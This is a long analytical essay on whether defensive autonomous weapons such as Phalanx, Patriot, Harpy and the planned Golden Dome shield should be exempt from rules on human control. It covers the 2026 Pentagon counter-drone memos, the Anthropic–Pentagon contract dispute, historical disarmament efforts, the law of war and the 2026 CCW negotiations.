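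A drone that finds its own targets needs more changes. Its developers would have to train the recognition software on pictures of vehicles or people, which are harder to pick out against fields and buildings than a Shahed is against the sky. They would also have to remove any minimum height and change the search area. These changes are difficult to do well, but an inspector examining the drone from outside would not see them.

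A manufacturer could make an interceptor drone harder to convert for ground attack, for example by using a sensor that works only against the sky or a fuze that will not arm near the ground. The drone would then be defensive by design, at least in the kind of target it can hit, but it could still help an attack. An advancing army could use it to destroy the reconnaissance drones that direct the defenders' artillery.

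### Harpy, an autonomous weapon for attack

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, is by contrast designed to help aircraft attack by destroying air defenses. It recognizes a radar by comparing its transmissions with stored examples. A commander chooses the area and the types of radar, but nobody selects the particular radar it hits. An American equivalent would not qualify for the defensive exemption, so it would need the Pentagon's senior review.

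Harpy nevertheless has some of the features that are supposed to make defensive weapons safer. It targets an object, and few civilian objects transmit signals like those of an air defense radar. Such signals are arguably better evidence than the Patriot crew had in 2003, when their computer misidentified a descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile.

Other features of Harpy count against it. It can search a large area for hours, and the radar signal it homes in on does not show who is standing beside the radar or whether there is a hospital next door. The signal may not show whose radar it is, either. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air defense system, so a weapon that targeted S-300 radars would have to rely on location to avoid hitting its own side's.

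Whether a weapon needs a human operator is a separate question from whether it attacks or defends. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes Harpy, also sells Harop, a related weapon that sends video to an operator who can choose the target. Harop is also used for attack, but it leaves more of the decision to a person than the defensive Phalanx does in automatic mode.

### The 2026 American counter-drone memos

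The US military is trying to get counter-drone weapons into service faster. Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo on September 28, 2026, which the Pentagon released on October 2. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that the memo is meant to speed up safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies. The memo also orders a single approval process for connecting tested systems to military networks, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks.

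Hegseth then issued a corrected copy dated November 5. The guidance requires officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction mostly changes the legal review process. Completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the new copy drops a line on coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. It is unclear whether this removes a check or only changes who handles it.

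According to Vincent, the memos speed up the approval of equipment but do not change who approves a shot or how much a weapon may do alone. They still matter for the defensive exemption, because a supervised weapon that protects a base from drones already skips the senior review, which leaves the ordinary process as its main check. Hegseth has now put pressure on that process to approve weapons faster. An official who delays a weapon must report the delay as a risk, but Vincent mentions no matching duty for an official who approves one too soon.

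Haste is easier to justify at a base under attack in a war zone than at a base in the United States. The memos partly respond to unauthorized drones over American bases, and officials fear some of the drones are spying. A spying drone is a threat, but shooting it down does not stop an attack under way, and many civilian aircraft may be flying near a domestic base.

### Golden Dome and the price of a human decision

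Golden Dome is President Trump's planned shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Trump ordered work on it in January 2025 and put its cost at $175 billion that May. The shield would link existing defenses on land and at sea with new sensors and interceptors in orbit. The Space Force began awarding contracts for prototype interceptors in November 2025. SecurityWeek still called Golden Dome a future program in March 2026, and apparently no space-based interceptor is operational yet.

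The Pentagon does not seem to have disclosed who or what would approve a Golden Dome shot. But Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, brought up the missile shield when he discussed the military's wish for autonomous weapons with the online publication Pirate Wires.

A space-based interceptor would ideally hit a missile while its engines are burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. A solid-fueled intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three minutes. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to reach the missile in time. The shield therefore needs enough interceptors that one is always within range.

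A rough calculation shows how the time people take to decide affects that number. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor averages 5 kilometers a second. If people take *t* seconds to decide, the interceptor can travel *d* = 5 × (135 − *t*) kilometers. The number needed is at least the area of the sphere on which the satellites orbit divided by the area each one covers, or 4π*R*² / π*d*² = 4(*R*/*d*)². For satellites 500 kilometers up, *R* is about 6,870 kilometers.

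| Time taken to decide | Distance an interceptor can cover | Interceptors needed for one shot at one missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 675 km | about 410 |
| 30 seconds | 525 km | about 690 |
| 60 seconds | 375 km | about 1,340 |
| 90 seconds | 225 km | about 3,730 |

A real design would differ, for example by concentrating its orbits over certain latitudes. Ten missiles launched together from one place would require about ten times as many interceptors. The ratios between the rows matter more than the totals. Under these assumptions, giving people 30 seconds to decide raises the number of interceptors by about two thirds, and giving them one minute raises it to more than triple. Human approval is possible but expensive, so a government could be tempted to give it up.

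Michael thinks automatic fire carries little risk here because the interception happens in space. That is a fair point about stray aircraft, but other rockets also fly to space. For the first few minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a long-range missile, and the system has to launch its interceptor before anyone can tell where the rocket is going. China and Russia together make roughly 100 orbital launches a year, some with crews aboard, and neither has ever fired a long-range missile at the United States. If software mistook one in 1,000 of these launches for an attack, it would fire on a harmless rocket about once a decade.

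The actual rate could be much lower, because most space rockets leave from known sites and governments often announce launches in advance. But announcements don't always reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and raised an alarm about a possible American missile. They had several minutes to watch the rocket fly away from them, but an interceptor that has to hit a rocket while its engines are burning would not have that long. Shooting down a space rocket by mistake could kill its crew and would look to its owner like the start of a war.

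Officials could keep the interceptors under manual control in quiet times and allow automatic fire only when they expected an attack, much as the Missouri's crew did with Phalanx. That would prevent most peacetime accidents, but it would leave the country exposed to a surprise attack. It would also put the shield in automatic mode during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons for "local defense," but the exemption probably would not cover automatic fire by such a shield. The directive stretched that phrase by adding networked defense, yet a shield over a whole country is still hard to call local. The interceptors could also serve as offensive weapons, because anything that can hit an accelerating missile can probably hit a satellite, whose path is predictable days ahead.

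### How a shield can make war more likely

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defensive weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned space-based interceptors and limited each country to two missile defense sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country.

An example with invented numbers shows why both governments thought they were safer without shields. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 80. If the other side attacks with everything, 920 warheads get through and the shield makes little difference. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the other side can retaliate with only 100, and the shield stops 80 of those. The shield therefore protects its owner far better if the owner strikes first.

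The rival can make the same calculation. It may build more missiles, or plan to launch them at the first warning so that it doesn't lose them, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. This can happen even if nobody uses the shield aggressively and each interceptor only destroys a weapon on its way to kill people.

Defenders of missile shields reply that 20 warheads would still kill millions, so no sane leader would count on a leaky shield and strike first. A shield can also stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Leaders who expect to survive the first missiles have less reason to retaliate before they know what is happening. Supporters can also point out that the American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years after the United States left the treaty in 2002.

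In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal, and China has been quickly expanding its own nuclear arsenal. Both governments had other reasons to build weapons, so it is hard to say how much missile defense contributed. The reply is convincing for a few dozen interceptors aimed at North Korea. It is weaker for Golden Dome, which is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles and, if it worked well, would threaten both countries' ability to retaliate.

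### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Michael used Golden Dome as an example in his negotiations with Anthropic, and those negotiations became an accidental test of an exemption for defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." They did permit offensive cyber operations, so the company was not objecting to offense in general. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

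The two sides disagree about what happened when Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a hypothetical missile attack. Albergotti placed the exchange in early December 2025 and said it concerned hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defense official described a January meeting about an intercontinental missile and summed up Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied both accounts and said its proposed terms had always allowed missile defense. According to Albergotti, Amodei told Hegseth again on February 24, 2026 that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

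Michael gave a third version in a March 2026 court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The passage the court quotes does not mention missile defense, so both sides could be partly right if Anthropic had agreed to missile defense and wanted a call about other cases. Michael also said on a podcast that the company granted an exception for the hypersonic missile, which supports Anthropic on the main point. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits.

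If anyone did propose a phone call during an attack, Michael was right to reject it. With 90 seconds to respond, the military could not wait for a company to answer the phone. A standing exception agreed in advance would avoid that delay.

Michael also told Amodei in an email that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). This conflicts with his own department's directive, which exempts some weapons because they intercept attacks. It is also hard to reconcile with his favorite examples, the missile and the laser protecting sleeping soldiers, which persuade people because they are defensive.

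Michael's alternative is to grade autonomy by risk, and he said on the podcast that the military was developing procedures to do this. The accidents in earlier sections support him, because clutter, type of target and time explain more of the harm than whether the weapon was used for defense or offense. A laser that shoots at small drones over a remote base should be allowed more autonomy than a missile battery beside an airway.

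But grading by risk is a reason to set detailed limits, and the contract Michael wanted set none beyond the law. Under "all lawful uses," the Pentagon would do the grading, and it can change its own policy. Michael's office is also one of the three that must approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," as Toropin and O'Brien reported in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). His statement would still allow a weapon that people switch on and watch.

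Anthropic's position was also incomplete, because the company does not seem to have explained publicly why Claude would be reliable enough for missile defense but not for other autonomous weapons. If its reason is that an error matters less when the alternative is a missile hitting a city, then it is making a judgment about risk much like Michael's. It is also unclear what a general-purpose language model would add to the fast, specialized software that already aims weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot.

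After the negotiations failed, Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts it out of sensitive military systems. Courts have since disagreed about the label. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge thought the government could not use that law to blacklist a company for openly enforcing limits on its product.

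Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before. Meanwhile, Michael said by September that the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, as Constantin reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). He has also said that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms Anthropic refused.

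### Whether a missile-defense exception can stay narrow

Anthropic described its exception as covering "missile defense and similar uses," a phrase that could cover a great deal. American military doctrine has long counted attacks on missile launchers as missile defense, so even that term could include bombing a launcher before it fires. The table compares Anthropic's phrase with two invented alternatives. One allows "intercepting weapons that are attacking American territory or forces." The other allows "intercepting uncrewed weapons in flight, within an approved area and period, under an operator who can stop the engagement."

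| Use | "Missile defense and similar uses" | Weapons attacking territory or forces | Uncrewed weapons in flight, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy a missile falling toward a city | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Destroy drones attacking a base | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shoot down an approaching bomber and its crew | Unclear | Probably allowed | Not allowed |
| Bomb a missile on its launcher | Unclear | Unclear, if the launch seems imminent | Not allowed |
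| Destroy a satellite that helps guide missiles | Unclear | Unclear | Not allowed |
| Protect an American bomber from missiles during a raid | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the area includes its route |

The narrowest wording excludes most of the doubtful targets, so if Michael thought no exception could work, he was wrong. Negotiators drew a similar line in 1997, when the United States and Russia agreed on speed limits for interceptors and test targets to separate defenses against shorter-range missiles from those that the ABM Treaty restricted. The agreements never took effect, but they relied on properties each side could measure.

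Michael's worry about the next twenty years is more serious, because a precise exception will leave out threats that nobody has thought of yet. Both sides could handle some of that by reviewing the list every year and agreeing before a war on emergency additions. A military would still have to accept that a supplier might refuse, which Michael did not want to do.

The exception would be harder to enforce than to write. The court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Software that can match interceptors to incoming missiles could also help match bombs to trucks, and a supplier that cannot see how its software is used can only ask, which may create distrust. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used its AI, according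 to Michael's account in Fortune (2026). Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

A technical limit would be more reliable than a promise. A supplier could provide a separate model that accepts only radar tracks of objects in flight and let an independent auditor check its records. This would make it much harder to use the model against launchers or people on the ground.

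No such limit would stop an attacker from using the exception in an offensive war, because a missile fired at the attacker's bomber during a raid is still an uncrewed weapon in flight. Restricting the exception to American soil would rule out that use, but it would also bar Michael's laser from every overseas base where soldiers are sleeping.

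## Attempts to write the distinction into treaties

Anthropic and the Pentagon only had to agree between themselves on what counted as missile defense. A treaty needs wording that rival governments will accept, and each government considers how that wording would affect its own weapons. Governments tried to agree on such wording on a large scale in 1932 and failed.

### The 1932 disarmament conference

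The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegates from about 60 countries. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, proposed banning the weapons that most helped an attacker, an approach called qualitative disarmament. The idea was that if no country could break through its neighbor's defenses, none would need a large army. In April the delegates accepted the principle and asked expert commissions to identify the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defenses or most threatening to civilians.

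The experts could not agree on a list.

| Weapon | The case for calling it offensive | The case against |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having any, wanted all tanks on the list | Britain objected only to heavy tanks, and France reportedly wanted a limit of around 70 tons, about the weight of its own largest model |
| Submarines | Britain and the United States remembered German attacks on merchant ships | France and several smaller naval powers saw them as a cheap way to protect a coast |
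| Battleships | Countries with few of them pointed out that they could shell a distant shore | Britain and the United States, which had the largest fleets, denied that they were especially offensive |
| Heavy guns | They could destroy frontier fortresses | They could also defend a fortress or a coast |

In June, President Herbert Hoover proposed to simplify matters by abolishing all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns. The conference did not adopt his plan. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks petered out the following year.

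Governments mostly called a weapon offensive if their rivals had more of it. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga reportedly joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end you are looking at. But the distinction was also hard to draw in itself, because a country that has lost a province may need tanks to take it back.

Modern defensive exemptions avoid part of this problem. The delegates in 1932 had to sort whole classes of weapon, whereas the Pentagon's directive exempts particular uses, such as intercepting an attack on a base. It is easier to agree that shooting down an incoming missile is defensive than to agree on what a tank is for. But the problem remains when a battery that intercepts missiles can also fire at aircraft over a neighboring country.

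### What Jervis and Levy concluded

The American political scientist Robert Jervis examined whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He was interested in how one country's efforts to protect itself can frighten others. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a government can protect itself without alarming its neighbors, and a neighbor that buys offensive weapons reveals its plans. Jervis described a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of your territory but cannot enter the enemy's. He thought that no simple definition would work and that some weapons could not be classified, but that the distinction was still useful in many cases.

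Range and mobility matter most under this definition. A fixed fortification counts as defensive, but a mobile air defense missile is harder to classify because it can move forward with an army. In 1973 such missiles protected Egyptian troops crossing the Suez Canal by keeping the Israeli air force away. Jervis also recognized that nuclear weapons nearly reverse the labels, because missile defenses around one country's cities threaten its rival's ability to retaliate. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty understood this too.

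Jack Levy was more skeptical. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), he found that scholars meant different things by an offensive or defensive advantage. Some meant how easily an army could conquer territory, and others meant the properties of weapons, the resources an attacker needed, or the benefit of striking first. A claim that is plausible under one meaning can be false under another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in its existing form.

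Jervis and Levy disagree less than they seem to, because Jervis was asking a fairly narrow question and Levy was criticizing a whole literature. A ship's automatic gun illustrates both views. It is defensive by Jervis's definition because it cannot conquer anything, but it can also make an invasion easier. Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons have likewise served tactical defense, which can support a strategic offensive.

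Jervis and Levy were not asking which weapons are safe to leave to a machine, and their answers are a poor guide to that question. Minefields fit Jervis's definition as well as almost anything, yet they cannot recognize a civilian. Kallenborn offers a more relevant reason to expect defensive weapons to be safer. Defenders often know the ground they will fight on and can influence it, while an attacker's software may encounter weather, buildings and vegetation that its developers never trained it on. This advantage depends on familiarity with the surroundings, though, and defenders operating a ship in a crowded foreign strait have much less of it.

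### Defensive fire is an attack in the law of war

The main treaty on the conduct of war does not distinguish between offense and defense. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence." An anti-aircraft battery that shoots down a bomber is therefore carrying out an attack under the protocol, and its commander has the same basic duties as the bomber's crew.

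Distinction means directing fire only at military targets. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack if they learn it would break the other rules.

When an automatic gun protects a base beside a town, distinction is easy to satisfy, because an incoming rocket is plainly a military target. Proportionality is harder, because it depends on where the rocket will land. If the computer predicts that it will land on empty ground inside the base, the military advantage of hitting it is close to zero, and a burst whose stray rounds could fall on a market would probably be unlawful. If the rocket is heading for a barracks, the same burst may be lawful. Precaution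 affects decisions people make long before the rocket arrives, such as where to put the gun, in which directions to block the gun from firing, and whether to buy ammunition that explodes in the air after a miss.

Defense can still affect what the law requires in a particular case. "Feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, so an officer with five seconds to respond has to check less than a pilot who has planned a raid for a week. Saving the lives of a ship's crew also counts as a military advantage. But an attacker who suddenly comes under fire gets the same allowances, because they depend on time and on what is at stake. A commander who knows in advance that nobody will have time to check each target has more reason to take precautions before switching the weapon on.

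The article has limits. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses and otherwise relies on older law. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as binding customary law. Even so, no government seriously argues that a defensive mission allows a missile crew to ignore the risk to an airliner.

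### The 2015 letter and later campaigns

The word "offensive" returned to the debate in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The signers, including Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." They feared an arms race. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power developed them, they argued, factories could produce them cheaply and they would reach terrorists and dictators. The signers called them the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow and said they were well suited to assassination and to killing members of a particular ethnic group.

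The letter does not define "offensive" or explain why the word was chosen. The most likely explanation is that the signers wanted to exempt existing defenses. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, which covers Phalanx, the gun that protects naval crews from missiles, when it is in automatic mode. Without the word "offensive," they would have been asking navies to give up that protection.

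The word "offensive" doesn't fit the letter's own argument well. Assassination and ethnic killing are frightening because the weapon picks out people. A dictator could also use an automatic turret to "defend" a palace against protesters. The letter's example, a small armed quadcopter that hunts people who match a description, would be just as easy to copy and smuggle if an army had bought it to guard a border.

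Later appeals mostly dropped the word "offensive". A 2017 letter from the founders of robotics and AI companies and a 2018 pledge, both organized by the same institute, referred to "lethal" autonomous weapons instead. The European Parliament kept the distinction in a 2018 resolution, which said that weapons designed to defend platforms, forces and populations against missiles, munitions and aircraft did not count as lethal autonomous weapons. It added that human operators should decide whether to fire on aircraft with people aboard. This provision matters more for safety than the exemption, because it would have required a human decision for the targets that air defense crews have most often misidentified.

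### Rules that draw the line elsewhere

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed rules that do not mention offense or defense. The latest version, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have people as their target profile. The quoted phrase closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The ICRC also supports a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

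Any remaining autonomous weapons could fire only at objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with objects that are military only because of their current use. A tank rarely stops being a military object, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon fires.

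The ICRC gives several reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police might adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Criminals or armed groups could also get hold of them. Using the weapons for defense does not reduce any of these dangers.

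A more complicated scheme comes from Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they build on five levels of control described by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
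3. A program chooses the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program chooses the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program chooses the target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the stricter levels the default and have governments agree on exceptions for particular weapons and circumstances. They reserve the fourth level for systems that only defend against objects, such as incoming missiles. They want a human in control to catch malfunctions, take responsibility and make a moral judgment about the people under attack. The need for moral judgment is weaker when the target is a missile, because nobody is aboard. Malfunctions still need to be caught, and an operator with two seconds to veto an interception has little chance of catching one.

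The proposals give different answers for several weapons, here assumed to be choosing their own targets.

| Weapon | Ban on "offensive" weapons | ICRC | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that destroys missiles | Allowed | Allowed if its effects are predictable | Allowed if a person can veto the shot |
| Missile battery that shoots at crewed military aircraft | Probably allowed | Allowed if its effects are predictable | Depends on whether a crewed aircraft counts as an object |
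| Sentry gun that shoots intruders | Unclear | Banned | A person must at least approve the shot |
| Harpy searching for enemy radars | Banned | Allowed if its effects are predictable | A person must at least approve the shot |

The ICRC's rule is the easiest to apply before anyone switches a weapon on, because the kind of target is part of the weapon's design and settings. It also deals best with sentry guns. It is weakest on air defense near civilian traffic. A battery set to fire only at military aircraft complies with the rule on targets even if it is bad at recognizing them, so only the requirement of predictability protects civilian aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini could address this by saying that a crewed aircraft is not an anti-materiel target. They would be stricter than the ICRC about Harpy, which makes sense if less control is acceptable because a defender has no time.

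The Holy See went further at the UN talks in August 2026, asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "or whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life," according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Such a ban would rule out some automatic defenses over cities, where falling debris may kill someone even though the interception saves many more people.

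### How the UN talks treat air defense

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in a CCW group of experts that works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed the "in- or exclusion of existing (defensive) systems" among the controversial points in deciding which weapons to cover.

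The drafts never openly settled that point. The December 18, 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* does not mention air defense. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and leaves room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems." It would also have limited the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC says a restriction to objects that are military by nature had been dropped by the summer, and asked for it to be restored.

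Much of the argument over air defense was about the word "lethal." At the talks in 2025, Singapore wanted to cover only weapons "designed to kill," and Israel, South Korea and the United States also supported narrow readings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Norway objected that this would limit the discussion to weapons aimed at people. A gun designed to destroy missiles would then fall outside any treaty, and so might a drone designed to destroy tanks, even if the crews died. Singapore's wording would therefore have exempted defensive weapons without using the word "defensive," along with some attacking weapons.

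The same dispute continued on August 31, 2026, when the United States and India asked to add "with lethal force" to the definition. Russia wanted the definition to mention causing death, because it would otherwise cover weapons that only damaged infrastructure. China wanted it to cover weapons designed to kill people and to leave out technologies that have existed for a long time, which would probably exclude many older air defenses. France replied that the law of war has no definition of lethality, and Switzerland said that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker intended.

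Protocol III, an earlier part of the same convention that restricts incendiary weapons, shows why Switzerland's point matters. It covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Armies have used white phosphorus shells that cause severe burns but fall outside the protocol because their stated purpose is to make smoke or light. An exemption for weapons designed for defense would invite the same kind of argument about any missile that can also hit ground targets.

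The group adopted its report on September 4. According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the definition now covers a system that can find, choose and fire on targets by itself and kill someone by doing so. This gave the United States and Russia the mention of death they wanted. But in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or function and not adopted them. The United Nations transcript of that day also records his view, as chair, that a weapon is covered if it chooses targets from a category, but not if people have picked out a particular formation for it to attack.

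Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode therefore appear to be lethal autonomous weapons under this text. Both can kill the crew of an aircraft, and both select targets from a category of approaching objects. As Pakistan's delegate stressed, this does not make them illegal, because the prohibitions are in other paragraphs. A government would have to show that it could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, and that people exercised judgment and control over it. A crew that turned on a gun for one missile attack could probably meet that standard more easily than one that left it on for weeks.

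The adopted text is also hard to apply to networked defenses. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL:Talk! that it covers weapons and components "operating together," while earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, a radar may find the target, a computer may confirm it and a separate unit may fire. The combination can change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can be sure in advance which equipment belongs to the autonomous weapon. Ships and batteries that share radar data for missile defense work in much this way.

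Exemptions are still an open question because the final text keeps a clause allowing later changes to the definition, and Italy had suggested leaving any exclusion of specific systems to treaty negotiations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that one paragraph on control does not prevent autonomous functions "for self-protection and navigation" within limits that a person has approved. If other governments read the paragraph similarly, they could recreate a defensive exemption. It would be broader than the Pentagon's because "self-protection" might include firing at people.

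### The November 2026 Review Conference

Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough. Most governments that took a position wanted to go further. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 supported doing so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

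The decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the "protocol" had become an "instrument." Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," and both had been removed by 3:30.

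The governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," but left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, blames both Russia and the United States for the weak outcome. The account attributes the final objections to Russia, though. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to opposition from both countries.

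International law therefore has no rule on whether automatic air defenses deserve special treatment, and the consensus requirement makes one unlikely soon. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did. They could then adopt the ICRC's position on human targets, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join.

### Whether air defense has lowered the standard

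Leaving air defenses out of the debate may have consequences, as international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of more than two dozen air defense systems. Over several decades, militaries automated more of the work of finding, tracking and choosing targets, and left operators to monitor the systems. Bode and Watts found that these operators often lacked what they needed for real control: an understanding of how the system reached its conclusions, a good picture of what was happening around them, and time to think.

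Governments rarely decided openly that this amount of control was acceptable. In Bode and Watts's view, they made it seem normal by buying the systems and using them year after year. Diplomats then treated air defenses as familiar and unproblematic while they debated future weapons. A military that wants an autonomous attack drone can now point to an operator with a veto and say this has been enough for missile defense since the 1980s.

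Defenders of existing practice can reply that using a weapon in an emergency does not set a standard for every other weapon. Under international law, a custom becomes binding only if states follow it consistently and believe the law requires it, as Turkey's delegate pointed out in a different argument at the August talks. Navies use automatic guns because people are too slow, and that reason does not apply to a drone that hunts trucks. Scharre and Horowitz's argument from decades of accepted use supports this reply.

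The reply is right about the law, but Bode and Watts mainly describe what officials come to regard as normal. Hawley's complaint that "a warm body" at the Patriot controls could pass for human control is good evidence for their claim. Emil Michael, in making his case to Anthropic, also moved from missiles and drones over a sleeping base to a contract allowing "all lawful uses." It is harder to show that air defense caused the lower standard, since militaries would have wanted autonomous attack drones anyway because jamming cuts their radio links and pilots are scarce.

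Practice also varies more than the argument suggests. Galluch and the Missouri's crew both reserved automatic fire for when an attack was likely or under way. If a treaty made that a rule, air defense could raise the standard for other weapons. A government that wanted an attack drone to have the same autonomy as a ship's gun would then have to accept the same limits on when and for how long the drone could be switched on.

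## Moral arguments for treating defense differently

Automatic air defense may seem normal after decades of use, but that does not make it right. Supporters of the defensive exemption still have to explain why a machine may decide to fire when it defends but not when it attacks. The main moral arguments appeal to the attacker's liability, necessity, human dignity, responsibility and the conditions for starting a war justly.

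### The attacker's liability

Most people think someone who attacks without justification loses some of their protection against harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls such a person "liable" to defensive force, meaning that a defender who has to kill them does not wrong them. If attackers are liable and other people usually are not, a weapon that fires only at attackers should wrong fewer people.

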